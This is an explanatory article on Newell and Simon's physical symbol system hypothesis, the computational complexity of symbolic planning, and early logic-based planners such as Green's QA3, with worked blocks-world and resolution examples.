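# The physical symbol system hypothesis and the computational cost of symbolic planning

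## Symbolic AI, the planning problem and how difficulty is measured

In symbolic artificial intelligence, a program stores knowledge in symbols that a person can read, such as logical formulas or if-then rules, and reaches its answers by inference or search over those symbols. This approach dominated AI research from the mid-1950s until the mid-1990s. Two of its founders were Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built their research group at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. In 1955 and 1956 they and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. They followed it with the General Problem Solver, which they intended for problems in any subject. In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, the claim that manipulating symbols is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

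In symbolic AI, a planner is a program that receives a description of the world, a goal and a list of available actions, and works out in advance what to do. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) reported in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field, that symbolic AI researchers had long assumed a planner would be a central component of any artificial agent. Proofs that planning is slow or impossible in general therefore mattered for the whole symbolic approach to building agents.

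### A planning problem with three blocks

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds. The usual illustration is the blocks world, in which a robot arm moves a few cube-shaped blocks on a table, one at a time. The blocks world has little practical significance, but it is clear and simple. Slaney and Thiébaux write in *Blocks World* that it has been by far the most common example in the planning literature since the 1960s.

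The textbook chapter *Classical Planning* describes a version with blocks A, B and C. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it.

- Initial state: C is on A; A and B are on the table; B and C are clear.
- Goal: A is on B, and B is on C.
- Action Move(b, x, y), which takes block b off x and puts it on block y. Its preconditions are that b is on x, that b and y are clear, and that b, x and y are all different. Its effects are that b is on y and x is clear, while b is no longer on x and y is no longer clear.

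A second action, MoveToTable(b, x), puts a block on the table. It needs its own definition because the table always has room for another block. Two conventions keep the description short: any fact not listed in the state is false, and an action changes only the facts listed in its effects.

One solution has three steps. MoveToTable(C, A) frees A, Move(B, Table, C) puts B on C, and Move(A, Table, B) puts A on top.

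Every arrangement of the blocks is a state, and every legal move links one state to another. The states and moves form a graph, and a plan is a path through it. Helmert (2026) lists all 13 arrangements of three blocks in *State-Space Search*. The table below sorts them by distance from the initial state. The letters of a tower run from top to bottom, so "CA + B" means C is on A and B stands alone.

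| Fewest moves from the initial state | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 0 | CA + B |
| 1 | A + B + C; CB + A; BCA |
| 2 | AB + C; AC + B; BA + C; BC + A; ACB |
| 3 | ABC (the goal); BAC; CAB; CBA |

The arrangement with all three blocks on the table is one move away from each of the six arrangements that have a stacked pair and a loose block. From each of those six, the arm can also put the loose block on top of the pair to make a full tower, or move the top block of the pair onto the loose one. The graph therefore has 15 links, and the arm can make each move in either direction.

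A planner builds this graph as it searches, rather than starting with it in memory. *The State Space and Forward-Chaining State Space Search* (Kvarnström, 2018) describes the process. The planner begins with only the initial state and works out which actions are possible there and where each would lead. It adds the resulting states to a pool of states that it has found a way to reach but has not yet explored. It then picks one from the pool, expands it in the same way, and repeats until it picks a state where the goal holds. A planner that always picks the unexplored state nearest to the initial state goes through the table above row by row.

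Any method can handle 13 states, but Helmert counts 501 arrangements for five blocks, 58,941,091 for ten, and about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ for eighteen.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work grows with n, the size of the input. For a planning problem, the input is the written description of the state, goal and actions, which is tiny compared with the graph it defines. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if the number of steps multiplies by a fixed factor each time n increases by one, as 2ⁿ does. The table compares n³ and 2ⁿ on a machine that takes a billion steps a second.

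| n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware makes little difference to the last column. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can handle inputs ten times as large if the work grows as n³, but only about ten units larger if it grows as 2ⁿ.

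Kvarnström works through a case with 400 blocks that all start on the table and must end up in one tower. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that explores states in order of their distance from the start, would have to search roughly 10¹⁷³⁵ possibilities. Even if every particle in the universe were a processor that checked 10²⁰ states a second, the search would take more than 10¹⁶²⁰ years. Dijkstra's algorithm is efficient relative to the size of the graph, but the graph grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description.

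A problem can be easy even when its graph is far too large for blind search. A child could solve this one, because the arm only has to stack the blocks in the right order, which takes 399 moves. You can solve any blocks-world problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. This takes fewer than two moves per block, and simple algorithms find such a plan in time proportional to n, as Helmert notes.

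The procedure may move blocks that could have stayed in place. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the shortest plan in the blocks world. Planning researchers therefore distinguish satisficing planning, which looks for any plan that works, from optimal planning, which looks for the shortest or lowest-cost plan.

### The complexity classes

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no problems, so each kind of planning has a yes-or-no version. In plan existence, the question is whether any plan reaches the goal. In bounded plan length, it is whether a plan with at most k steps does. Theorists sort such problems into classes by the time or memory needed to solve them.

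P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Problems outside it are intractable.

NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer has to look up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Bounded plan length in the blocks world is also in NP, because a short plan serves as the proof and a computer can check it step by step.

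co-NP is the mirror image: here a "no" has a proof that is quick to check. Suppose a plan leaves the order of some steps open, and the question is whether block A ends up clear in every possible order. One order in which A ends up covered settles the matter with a "no". A "yes" may require looking at all the orders, and their number can be exponential.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains NP and co-NP because an algorithm can try every candidate proof in turn, reusing the same memory each time. Planning needs this larger class because even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the written-out plan is too long to serve as a quick proof. But a machine following the plan needs to store only the current state.

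EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory. At n = 300, a computation that used 2ⁿ memory cells would need more cells than the universe has particles.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that the question of whether a given program ever stops is undecidable. Planning can also be undecidable if the language for describing a planning problem can name infinitely many objects, which makes the number of states infinite too. *Classical Planning* calls plan existence in this case "semidecidable", meaning that some algorithm finds a plan whenever there is one but may run forever when there is none.

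A problem is "hard" for a complexity class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for the hard problem would then give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it.

3-SAT is the standard NP-complete problem. Its input is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. It translates easily into planning. Each variable starts out unset, and two actions, which apply only while it is unset, set it to true or false. Further actions mark a clause as satisfied once one of its parts is true, and the goal is to have every clause marked. A plan exists exactly when some assignment makes every clause true, so deciding whether a plan exists is at least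 as hard as 3-SAT.

All of these results describe the worst case. If a problem is outside P, no algorithm solves it correctly in polynomial time on every input. Most inputs may still be easy, and so may all the inputs that arise in a particular use. For example, plan existence is PSPACE-complete for planning problems in general, but a trivial procedure solves it in the blocks world. *Classical Planning* finds the same pattern in many domains, where bounded plan length is NP-complete and plan existence is in P. The results also describe how running time grows as inputs grow without limit, so they don't give the time needed for any single input. For any single input, there is a program that simply prints the answer.

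### Which results depend on P ≠ NP

Some limits are unconditional. No general algorithm can exist for an undecidable problem. An EXPSPACE-complete problem is intractable, because theorists have proved that EXPSPACE contains problems outside P.

The case for intractability is weaker for NP, co-NP and PSPACE. The translations that show a problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard are proven without assumptions, but concluding that the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm requires the assumption that P ≠ NP, which would also mean that P ≠ PSPACE. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but, writing on 3 December 2026, did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He also pointed out that the answer might matter less in practice than it seems to. Even if P = NP, the algorithm might be too slow to use, and P ≠ NP "could coexist with SAT solvers and neural nets" that handle the problems people care about.

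The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the stronger assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant c greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it is false, which Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The new algorithm replaces n in the exponent with a constant times n · log log n / √(log n), so its running time grows more slowly than exponentially but still much faster than any polynomial. The saving increases very slowly with n. At a million variables, the exponent is still about 97% of n, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant.

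*Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, by Bäckström and Jonsson, used the refuted hypothesis to show that many restricted planning problems have no subexponential algorithm. Those bounds are now unproven, though they may still be true for other reasons. The refutation does not affect the results that planning is NP-hard and PSPACE-complete. Confidence in P ≠ NP has barely changed. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his estimate of its probability from 97% to 95% after the refutation. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, about circuits that only add and multiply, and Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised his estimate to 96%.

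Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s drew practical conclusions from such theorems. In their survey, Wooldridge and Jennings took David Chapman's 1987 results to indicate that even refined planners would prove "unusable in any time-constrained system". That conclusion may not follow, because Chapman's theorems, like the later ones on plan existence, are about algorithms that must be right on every problem a description language can express. An agent with a deadline needs a workable plan in time for the particular problem it faces.

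## What Newell and Simon's hypothesis says

Newell and Simon received the Turing Award in October 1975 and used their lecture to propose two hypotheses. The physical symbol system hypothesis concerns the kind of machine that can be intelligent, and the heuristic search hypothesis concerns how such a machine solves problems. The lecture was published the following March as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. In it, Newell and Simon explain that both hypotheses rest on twenty years of experience with programs and that neither has a proof. Newell developed the symbol system hypothesis further in "Physical Symbol Systems", a paper he gave at the first meeting of the Cognitive Science Society in 1979 and published in 1980.

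### Symbols, expressions and processes

Newell and Simon use "symbol" to mean a physical pattern, such as a mark on paper or a set of voltages in a computer's memory. Symbols form an expression, or symbol structure, when copies of them stand in some physical relation, such as side by side. A blocks-world planner might store the fact that block C is on block A as the expression (ON C A), which contains three symbols. (ON A C) is a different expression because the same symbols are in a different order.

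The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. To compute the result of moving C to the table, the planner deletes (ON C A) and creates (ON C TABLE). A physical symbol system is a machine that produces a changing collection of such expressions and exists in a world that also contains other things.

Designation connects the expressions to that world. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. For example, the symbol C designates a particular block if a robot's program can use C to send the arm to that block, or if the program chooses a different plan when the block is somewhere else. The definition requires only this kind of access, so the symbol need not resemble the object and the system needs no conscious understanding.

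In 1980 Newell defined designation relative to a process. X designates Y for a process if the process's behaviour depends on Y whenever X is its input (quoted in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, Augusto's 2021 review of Newell and Simon's work). Newell also described how an expression gives access to something out of reach. The thing affects what the system records, and a process later reads the record and acts on it. For example, a robot's camera detects C on top of A, the program stores (ON C A), and a minute later the planner removes C before trying to lift A. If somebody has moved C in the meantime, the planner acts on an outdated record.

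Some expressions designate processes, and the system interprets such an expression by carrying out the process. For example, (MOVE-TO-TABLE C A) is data while a planner compares plans, but the same expression can serve as an instruction to the arm after the planner chooses a plan.

Newell and Simon added five requirements:

- **Arbitrary designation.** A symbol can designate any expression at all. Nothing in the symbol itself settles what it stands for.
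- **Expressions for every process.** For everything the machine is able to do, there is an expression that designates it.
- **Free creation and modification.** The machine has processes that can build any expression and change any expression in any way.
- **Stability.** An expression stays as it is until the machine changes or deletes it.
- **Essentially unbounded memory.** There is no practical limit on how many expressions the machine can hold.

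A thermostat fails this test because, although its state depends on the temperature of the room, it cannot build new expressions or describe its own operations. A system that meets all five requirements can write a new procedure and run it.

Ordinary general-purpose computers come close to meeting the definition, as Newell and Simon intended. They thought the closest relative was LISP, a programming language for manipulating lists of symbols that John McCarthy created in 1959 and 1960. According to UCSD's *Reading guide* to the 1980 paper, Newell defined a small example of a symbol system there and showed that it was equivalent to a universal machine. A universal machine is an abstract computer that can compute anything any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

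Newell and Simon traced how the definition developed. Logicians had treated symbols as meaningless tokens that people manipulated by fixed rules. Turing showed in the 1930s that a machine could manipulate them, and in the 1940s engineers built computers that stored their programs in the same memory as their data. Designation came with list processing in 1956, when a list could hold the address of another list and so give access to it. Newell and Simon recalled that some colleagues asked where the actual data were and found it strange that the symbols only led to further symbol structures.

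### The hypothesis and its terms

Newell and Simon's statement of the hypothesis is one sentence: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can show general intelligence if it is organised in the right way. This half of the hypothesis is less bold than it sounds, because symbol systems are equivalent to universal machines. If some computer program could be generally intelligent, a large enough symbol system could run it. But the equivalence ignores time, and a machine that imitates another may run far more slowly than the original.

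Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. Port's course notes, *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, reproduce passages of the 1980 paper in which Newell wrote that the symbols in such systems are the same symbols humans use every day. He thought the hypothesis explained how a mind can exist in a physical universe, and compared its place in cognitive science to that of evolution in biology.

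The claim that intelligence requires a symbol system is stronger than the claim that a computer can simulate anything that obeys physical laws. A computer can simulate a storm even though the storm contains no symbols. Newell and Simon claimed that an intelligent system itself works by storing and manipulating symbols, whatever material it is made of.

"General intelligent action" means intelligence with the same scope as human intelligence. In any real situation, a system with this intelligence can act in ways that suit its own ends and adapt to its environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity".

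That last qualifier matters for the theorems about planning. People count as intelligent under the definition even though nobody can work out the shortest plan for an arbitrary arrangement of a thousand blocks. A proof that no program solves every planning problem quickly is therefore compatible with the hypothesis. A system that always finished planning too late to act would not count as intelligent, because its behaviour would not suit the situation. Newell and Simon put no figures on the limits, so they left open how fast an intelligent system has to be.

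In 1980, Newell listed thirteen separate constraints on any theory of mind. The second was to "operate in real time", and others were to use vast amounts of knowledge, cope with errors and the unexpected, and learn from the environment. Augusto finds that the hypothesis addresses only a few of the thirteen in combination, namely using symbols and being realisable by a brain or another physical system. A machine can therefore be a physical symbol system and still think too slowly to be useful.

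### An empirical claim and the evidence for it

Newell and Simon called the hypothesis a "law of qualitative structure", a short, general statement that sets the terms for research in a whole science. Their examples included the doctrine that living things consist of cells and the theory that germs cause disease. They accepted that the hypothesis could be false. They knew of no way to derive the link between symbols and intelligence by logic alone, so only evidence about actual intelligent systems could support or refute it.

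Newell and Simon pointed out that the germ theory is important even though many diseases have other causes, because it directs researchers towards a particular kind of cause. But their claim that symbol manipulation is necessary for general intelligence allows no exceptions, so a single generally intelligent system that worked without manipulating symbols would refute it. The claim that it is sufficient is harder to refute, since a program may fail only because its designers organised it badly.

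Newell and Simon's evidence for sufficiency was the record of working programs. They regarded each new program as an experiment. Researchers can inspect a program's internal workings, so a few runs are often enough to show why it fails.

The Logic Theorist was the earliest of these experiments. It worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into the new one by substituting terms. If it found none, it looked for a known statement of the form "if p then q" in which q matched the theorem, and then tried to prove p instead. Its builders wanted to learn how anyone manages to solve difficult problems. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) reported data from running the program. Its 38 proofs showed that a machine could do work that had seemed to require thought, though only in elementary logic.

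Newell, Shaw and Simon designed the General Problem Solver to separate the methods of problem solving from the facts about any one subject. A user supplied the objects, the operations on them and the kinds of difference that mattered, and the program supplied the method. Augusto notes that the program still solved only a limited class of tasks, those with clearly defined goals and solutions in several steps.

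By 1975 Newell and Simon could point to programs that interpreted visual scenes, handled natural language and designed things. Chess programs had advanced from legal play to the level of human beginners, and after ten or fifteen years they were competing with serious amateurs. Newell and Simon acknowledged that few programs performed at a professional level. The best-known exceptions they named were Arthur Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds. Programs that had to see, listen or steer a robot through real space were far below human ability. The evidence therefore supported sufficiency for a growing list of separate tasks, but extending that claim to general intelligence was an extrapolation.

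Their evidence for necessity came from psychology. Newell, Shaw and Simon had said in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) that a theory should predict how a person performs on a given task and explain which processes produce the performance. To find those processes, researchers asked people to think aloud while solving problems and transcribed what they said. The researchers then wrote programs meant to go through the same steps.

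Augusto describes a case in which the General Problem Solver simulated the thinking of an engineering student working on a logic problem. The starting expression combined two statements: if R then not P, and if not R then Q. The task was to turn it into the statement that P never holds without Q. (If P holds, R must be false, so Q holds.) The student and the program both applied permitted rules that changed one expression into another.

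A match of this kind is evidence that people sometimes reason by transforming symbols, but it is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, Newell and Simon had drawn many of the program's basic mechanisms from transcripts of people thinking aloud, so some agreement with such transcripts was to be expected. Second, doing logic consists of manipulating written symbols, so it is a poor test of whether people also use symbols to catch a ball or recognise a face. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whose book *Cognitive Psychology* (1967) helped found that field, considered programs a useful analogy for theories of the mind but, as Augusto reports, did not accept that they simulated human thinking.

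Newell and Simon also argued that their hypothesis had no competitors. Behaviourists explained action by links between stimulus and response, and Gestalt psychologists by the way the mind organises wholes. Neither school had stated its theory with the precision of a program or shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. This argument depends on there being no rival, and neural networks have since become one.

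### Problem solving as search

The symbol system hypothesis does not specify how a symbol system finds answers. Newell and Simon's second hypothesis is that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. The system represents possible solutions as symbol structures, then generates and modifies them until it produces one that solves the problem. It decides what to try next using heuristics, which are fallible information about where solutions are likely to lie.

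Newell and Simon began with a puzzle from Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. They answered that a problem has two parts, a test that identifies solutions and a generator that produces candidates. In a planning problem, the test checks whether a sequence of actions leads from the initial state to the goal, and the generator produces the sequences to be tested. A person can know exactly what would count as a solution and still have no way to produce one directly. For example, chess players can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that generates only winning moves.

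Search becomes difficult because the number of candidate states grows exponentially with depth. If each state leads to B new ones, a search that looks D steps ahead reaches Bᴰ states at the last level. With ten options at each step, that is a million states after six steps and a hundred million after eight.

Better information about which options to consider lowers B. Suppose a program can examine about a million states at the last level. With ten options per step it can search six steps ahead, with five between eight and nine, and with two about twenty. The number of states still grows exponentially in every case. Newell and Simon wrote that selectivity usually postpones the explosion and only rarely prevents it.

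Search can be intelligent only if the solutions follow some pattern, the system can detect that pattern, and the generator can change what it proposes in response. A four-digit combination lock fails the first condition. A wrong combination gives no hint about the right one, so intelligence can't improve on guessing among the 10,000 possibilities. The blocks world satisfies all three conditions. The goal fixes which block belongs under which, a program can check which blocks are already in their final position, and it can limit its proposals to moves that add to the finished part of a tower or clear the way for it.

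Newell and Simon illustrated the use of such information with the linear equation 5X + 12 = 2X + 1,437. A crude generator that tried whole numbers in order from zero would reach the answer on its 476th attempt. A better one compares the equation with the form a solution must have, X alone on the left and a number on the right. It subtracts the unwanted 2X from both sides to get 3X + 12 = 1,437, then subtracts 12 to get 3X = 1,425, and divides by 3 to get X = 475. Each step removes one difference between the current expression and the desired one, and the search never branches, so B equals one.

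Means-ends analysis was the core of the General Problem Solver. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. It used three kinds of goal: to turn one object into another, to reduce a particular difference between them, and to apply a particular operation. If the program could not yet apply the operation, it created a new goal to remove whatever prevented it.

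Suppose A and B are on the table, C is on A, and the only goal is to have A on B. The difference between the current state and the goal is that A is on the table, and moving A onto B would remove it. The arm cannot move A while C is on top of it, so the program sets a smaller goal of clearing A, which it can achieve by moving C to the table. It can then move A onto B. The program has found this two-step plan by working backward from the difference, without examining every move possible at the start.

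Means-ends analysis helps a program decide which direction to move in. A program must also decide which of the states it has reached to continue from. It can do this with best-first search, which always continues from the state that seems closest to the goal. Newell and Simon called both techniques "weak methods", for use when a system has too little information about a problem to avoid search. When it has enough, it can go straight to the answer, as with the equation.

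### Why an intelligent system needs heuristics

Newell and Simon argued that heuristic search is necessary because resources are limited. A machine would not need heuristics if it could explore every branch of an exponentially growing tree at once, taking the same time for each level however wide the tree became. But brains and computers can carry out very few operations in the time they have, relative to the problems they face, so their intelligence consists largely of choosing well what to do next.

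Exponential growth was thus one of the premises of the heuristic search hypothesis, ten years before the main theorems about planning. The theorems are more general, because Bᴰ describes only how much work tree search takes, whereas a hardness proof applies to every possible algorithm, often assuming that P ≠ NP. But Newell and Simon never promised a method that would be fast on every problem. They complained that researchers in automatic theorem proving had resisted heuristics that weren't proven complete, meaning guaranteed to find a solution whenever one exists. They wrote that nobody had complexity theorems for most real-life problems, and that the way to measure the difficulty of these problems was to build the best possible problem solvers and try them.

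They also expected progress from methods that avoid search. Studies of chess masters suggested to them that a master recognises about 50,000 patterns on the board, many of which bring a suitable move to mind at once. Another way to avoid search is to describe the problem differently. In one puzzle, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the remaining 62 squares must be covered with 31 tiles that each cover two adjacent squares. A program that tried every arrangement would need what Newell and Simon called "heavenly patience". But the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every tile covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

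Newell and Simon admitted that how a machine might discover such a description for itself was largely unexplored. The program might simply have to search through descriptions instead of arrangements.

### Brute force in chess

Chess was Newell and Simon's main example of the limits of speed. Programs of the time searched trees of up to a million branches. Grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred and played far better, because they considered only the few moves that mattered. Newell and Simon concluded that speed could not make up for a program's lack of knowledge. They granted that nothing in the theory of chess ruled out good play by brute-force search, but they judged it "a much less promising direction" than it had once seemed. They presented this as an important empirical finding.

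In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined more than 100 million positions a second on special-purpose chips, or at least 18 billion in three minutes. A chess position allows about 35 legal moves on average, so examining that many positions in a search of every line would reach between six and seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Deep Blue also used alpha-beta pruning, which chess programmers had adopted by the late 1950s. With this method, the program stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it already has. Pruning does not change the answer, and at best it doubles the depth, to about 13 moves.

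Newell and Simon's judgement about brute force was wrong. Deep Blue examined billions of positions before each move, which is the kind of search they had advised against. It didn't rely on brute force alone, since it searched forcing lines more deeply than others, used a library of openings and scored positions by thousands of features that its designers had worked out with the help of grandmasters. Newell and Simon had also thought that a program would probably need very large stores of chess knowledge to match human experts, but Deep Blue needed much less knowledge than a grandmaster has because it searched so much more.

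Deep Blue is consistent with both of Newell and Simon's hypotheses. It ran on programmable computers, represented positions as symbol structures and chose its moves by search, guided by fallible scores. If anything, its victory added a demanding task to those that symbol systems can perform.

Deep Blue's search also grew exponentially. Even with ideal pruning, each additional move of depth multiplied the work by about six, and searching to the end of the game remained far from feasible. Deep Blue won because searching a dozen or so moves ahead was enough to beat the best human player. The formula Bᴰ shows how the work grows with depth, but the depth a chess program needs cannot be derived from it.

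## Planning as proving a theorem

One way to build a planner is to describe the world in logic and have a program prove that the goal is reachable. The idea goes back to John McCarthy, who proposed a program called the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958). The advice taker would hold a list of sentences in a formal language, deduce statements and commands from them, and carry out each command it deduced. McCarthy's example was a person at a desk at home who has to get to the airport. Given sentences about where things are and when walking or driving is possible, the program would deduce that walking to the car and then driving would work. It would then deduce the command to walk to the car.

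McCarthy contrasted the advice taker with the Logic Theorist, whose builders had written its heuristics into the program itself. In the advice taker, the heuristics would also be sentences, so a user could improve the program's behaviour just by telling it things, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside.

Eleven years later, McCarthy and Hayes's *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solution to a problem follows, and the heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution. The paper dealt only with the epistemological part. It described a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", that would only check the steps of a proof found by the experimenter before acting on it. By the paper's definition, a program has enough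 information to solve a problem if its sentences logically imply that some strategy will work. That can be true even if no program could find the proof in a useful amount of time.

Logic on its own has no way to represent change, because a fact is either true or false. McCarthy had sketched a remedy in 1963, and McCarthy and Hayes developed it into the situation calculus, a way of writing about actions in first-order logic, the standard formal language built from "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists". Every fact that can change gets an extra term naming the situation in which it holds. On(C, A, S0) means that block C is on block A in the initial situation, S0. In the simplest version, an action is a function from one situation to another, so MoveToTable(C, A, S0) names the situation that results from taking C off A in S0 and putting it on the table. C can then be on A in the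 first situation and on the table in the second without contradiction.

### Reading a plan off a proof

Cordell Green, a researcher at the Stanford Research Institute, built a program that searched for such proofs. Green (1969), in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, describes this program, QA3, which could answer questions about stored facts as well as make plans. For a planning problem, the user supplies three kinds of formula:

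- facts about the initial situation;
- axioms for the actions, each of the form "in any situation where these preconditions hold, these effects hold in the situation that results from the action";
- the goal, written as "there exists a situation in which ...".

QA3 then tries to prove the goal formula and records which situation the proof relies on. The name of that situation contains the plan.

QA3's main rule of inference was resolution, which the logician J. A. Robinson published in 1965. Resolution works on clauses, which are formulas joined by "or". An implication such as "if p then q" becomes the clause "not p or q". The rule combines two clauses when one contains a formula and the other contains its negation. From "p or q" and "not p or r" it yields "q or r", because q must hold if p is false and r must hold if p is true.

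When formulas contain variables, the program first has to make them match. At(x, S0) and At(b, S0) become the same formula when b is substituted for x. This step, called unification, finds the most general substitution that makes two formulas identical.

A resolution proof works by refutation. The program adds the negation of the goal to the axioms and derives new clauses until it reaches a contradiction. The axioms and the negated goal then cannot all be true, so the goal follows from the axioms.

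Green's first planning example concerns an object at place b. A robot can push it from b to c and from c to d, and the goal is to have it at d. At(b, s) means that the object is at b in situation s, and push(b, c, s) is the situation that results from pushing it from b to c in s. The axioms and the goal are:

- At(b, S0).
- For every s, if At(b, s) then At(c, push(b, c, s)).
- For every s, if At(c, s) then At(d, push(c, d, s)).
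- Goal: there exists an s such that At(d, s).

The negated goal is that the object is not at d in any situation. Green extended ordinary resolution by attaching an extra term, Answer(s), to this clause. The term takes no part in the matching and only records what has replaced s. The proof takes seven lines and uses different letters for the variables of different axioms to make the substitutions easier to follow.

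| Line | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not At(d, s) or Answer(s) | Negated goal |
| 2 | not At(c, t) or At(d, push(c, d, t)) | Axiom for pushing from c to d |
| 3 | not At(c, t) or Answer(push(c, d, t)) | Lines 1 and 2, with s = push(c, d, t) |
| 4 | not At(b, u) or At(c, push(b, c, u)) | Axiom for pushing from b to c |
| 5 | not At(b, u) or Answer(push(c, d, push(b, c, u))) | Lines 3 and 4, with t = push(b, c, u) |
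| 6 | At(b, S0) | Initial situation |
| 7 | Answer(push(c, d, push(b, c, S0))) | Lines 5 and 6, with u = S0 |

Line 1 means "either the object is not at d in s, or s is an answer". By line 3, any situation with the object at c gives an answer, because the robot can push the object from there to d. Line 5 goes back one more step, to b. Line 6 supplies a situation where the object is at b, so only the answer remains in line 7. Without the Answer term, line 7 would be the empty clause, which marks a contradiction in resolution.

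Read from the inside out, the plan is to push the object from b to c, then from c to d. In this proof the program found the last action first, though Green points out that the order depends on how the program searches. Green also proved that the answer always follows from the axioms, whatever the search strategy, so the plan is certain to work if the axioms are true.

Some proofs show that a goal is reachable without showing how to reach it. Suppose action i takes a robot from a to either b or c, and the axioms do not determine which. Action j leads from b to the goal, and action k from c to the goal. QA3 could prove that the goal is reachable, but its answer would be "i then j, or i then k", which the robot cannot follow. Green dealt with this by rejecting clauses containing two answers that did not match and adding axioms for a conditional action. The plan then becomes "do i, then do j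 if that leads to b, otherwise do k".

### What QA3 solved

In the monkey and bananas problem, a monkey has to push a box under some bananas, climb onto it and reach for them. Green described the problem in eight axioms. QA3 found the three-step plan in 74 seconds on a shared computer, after generating 28 clauses.

For the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, Green used 13 axioms. QA3 generated 98 clauses, kept 25 of them and found the seven-move solution. By Green's count, of the 27 arrangements the rules allow, the search covered the eight on the solution path and only five others. QA3 also solved the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. It answered all 23 questions in a test set from another researcher, including 16 that an earlier program, DEDUCOM, had failed.

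Even the easiest questions took the program several seconds. Green blamed much of the slowness on the computer, which took about 1.5 milliseconds to make a single LISP function call. Green was already moving the program to a faster machine.

Choosing the axioms was a different kind of difficulty. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, reports that several people wrote axioms for the Tower of Hanoi and that many of their versions produced no solution. One improvement was to require that every move start from a legal stack of disks as well as end in one. The starting condition is redundant, because the puzzle begins in a legal position and every move keeps it legal. But QA3 worked backward from the goal, and without the condition it spent time on illegal positions.

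McCarthy had hoped that users of the advice taker would need little knowledge of the program. But users of QA3 had to know how it searched in order to write axioms it could use on harder problems.

### The frame problem

In Green's pushing example, only one fact changes, the position of the object. In most planning problems, several facts change. In the earlier blocks-world problem, C starts on A, and the plan is to move C to the table and then A onto B. Before the second move, the program has to prove that A is clear, that A is on the table and that B is clear.

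The axiom for moving C implies that A is clear. The other two facts were true in S0, but the axioms don't imply that they are still true after the first move. Logic has no built-in rule that an action changes only the facts listed as its effects, so the user has to add frame axioms, which state what each action does not change. One of the two needed here is "for every situation s, if block y is clear in s, then y is clear in MoveToTable(b, x, s)".

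The frame problem is how to avoid all these extra axioms. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* quotes Hayes's later description of the goal as an "economical and principled way" to state what an action changes without listing everything it leaves the same.

Each pairing of an action with a changeable fact needs about two frame axioms, one for a true fact that stays true and one for a false fact that stays false. With A kinds of action and F kinds of fact, that makes roughly 2 × A × F frame axioms. The blocks world has two kinds of action and two kinds of fact (what a block is on, and whether it is clear), so it needs about eight. A robot with 50 kinds of action and 200 kinds of fact would need about 20,000, whereas 200 axioms would be enough to describe all the changes if each action changed four facts.

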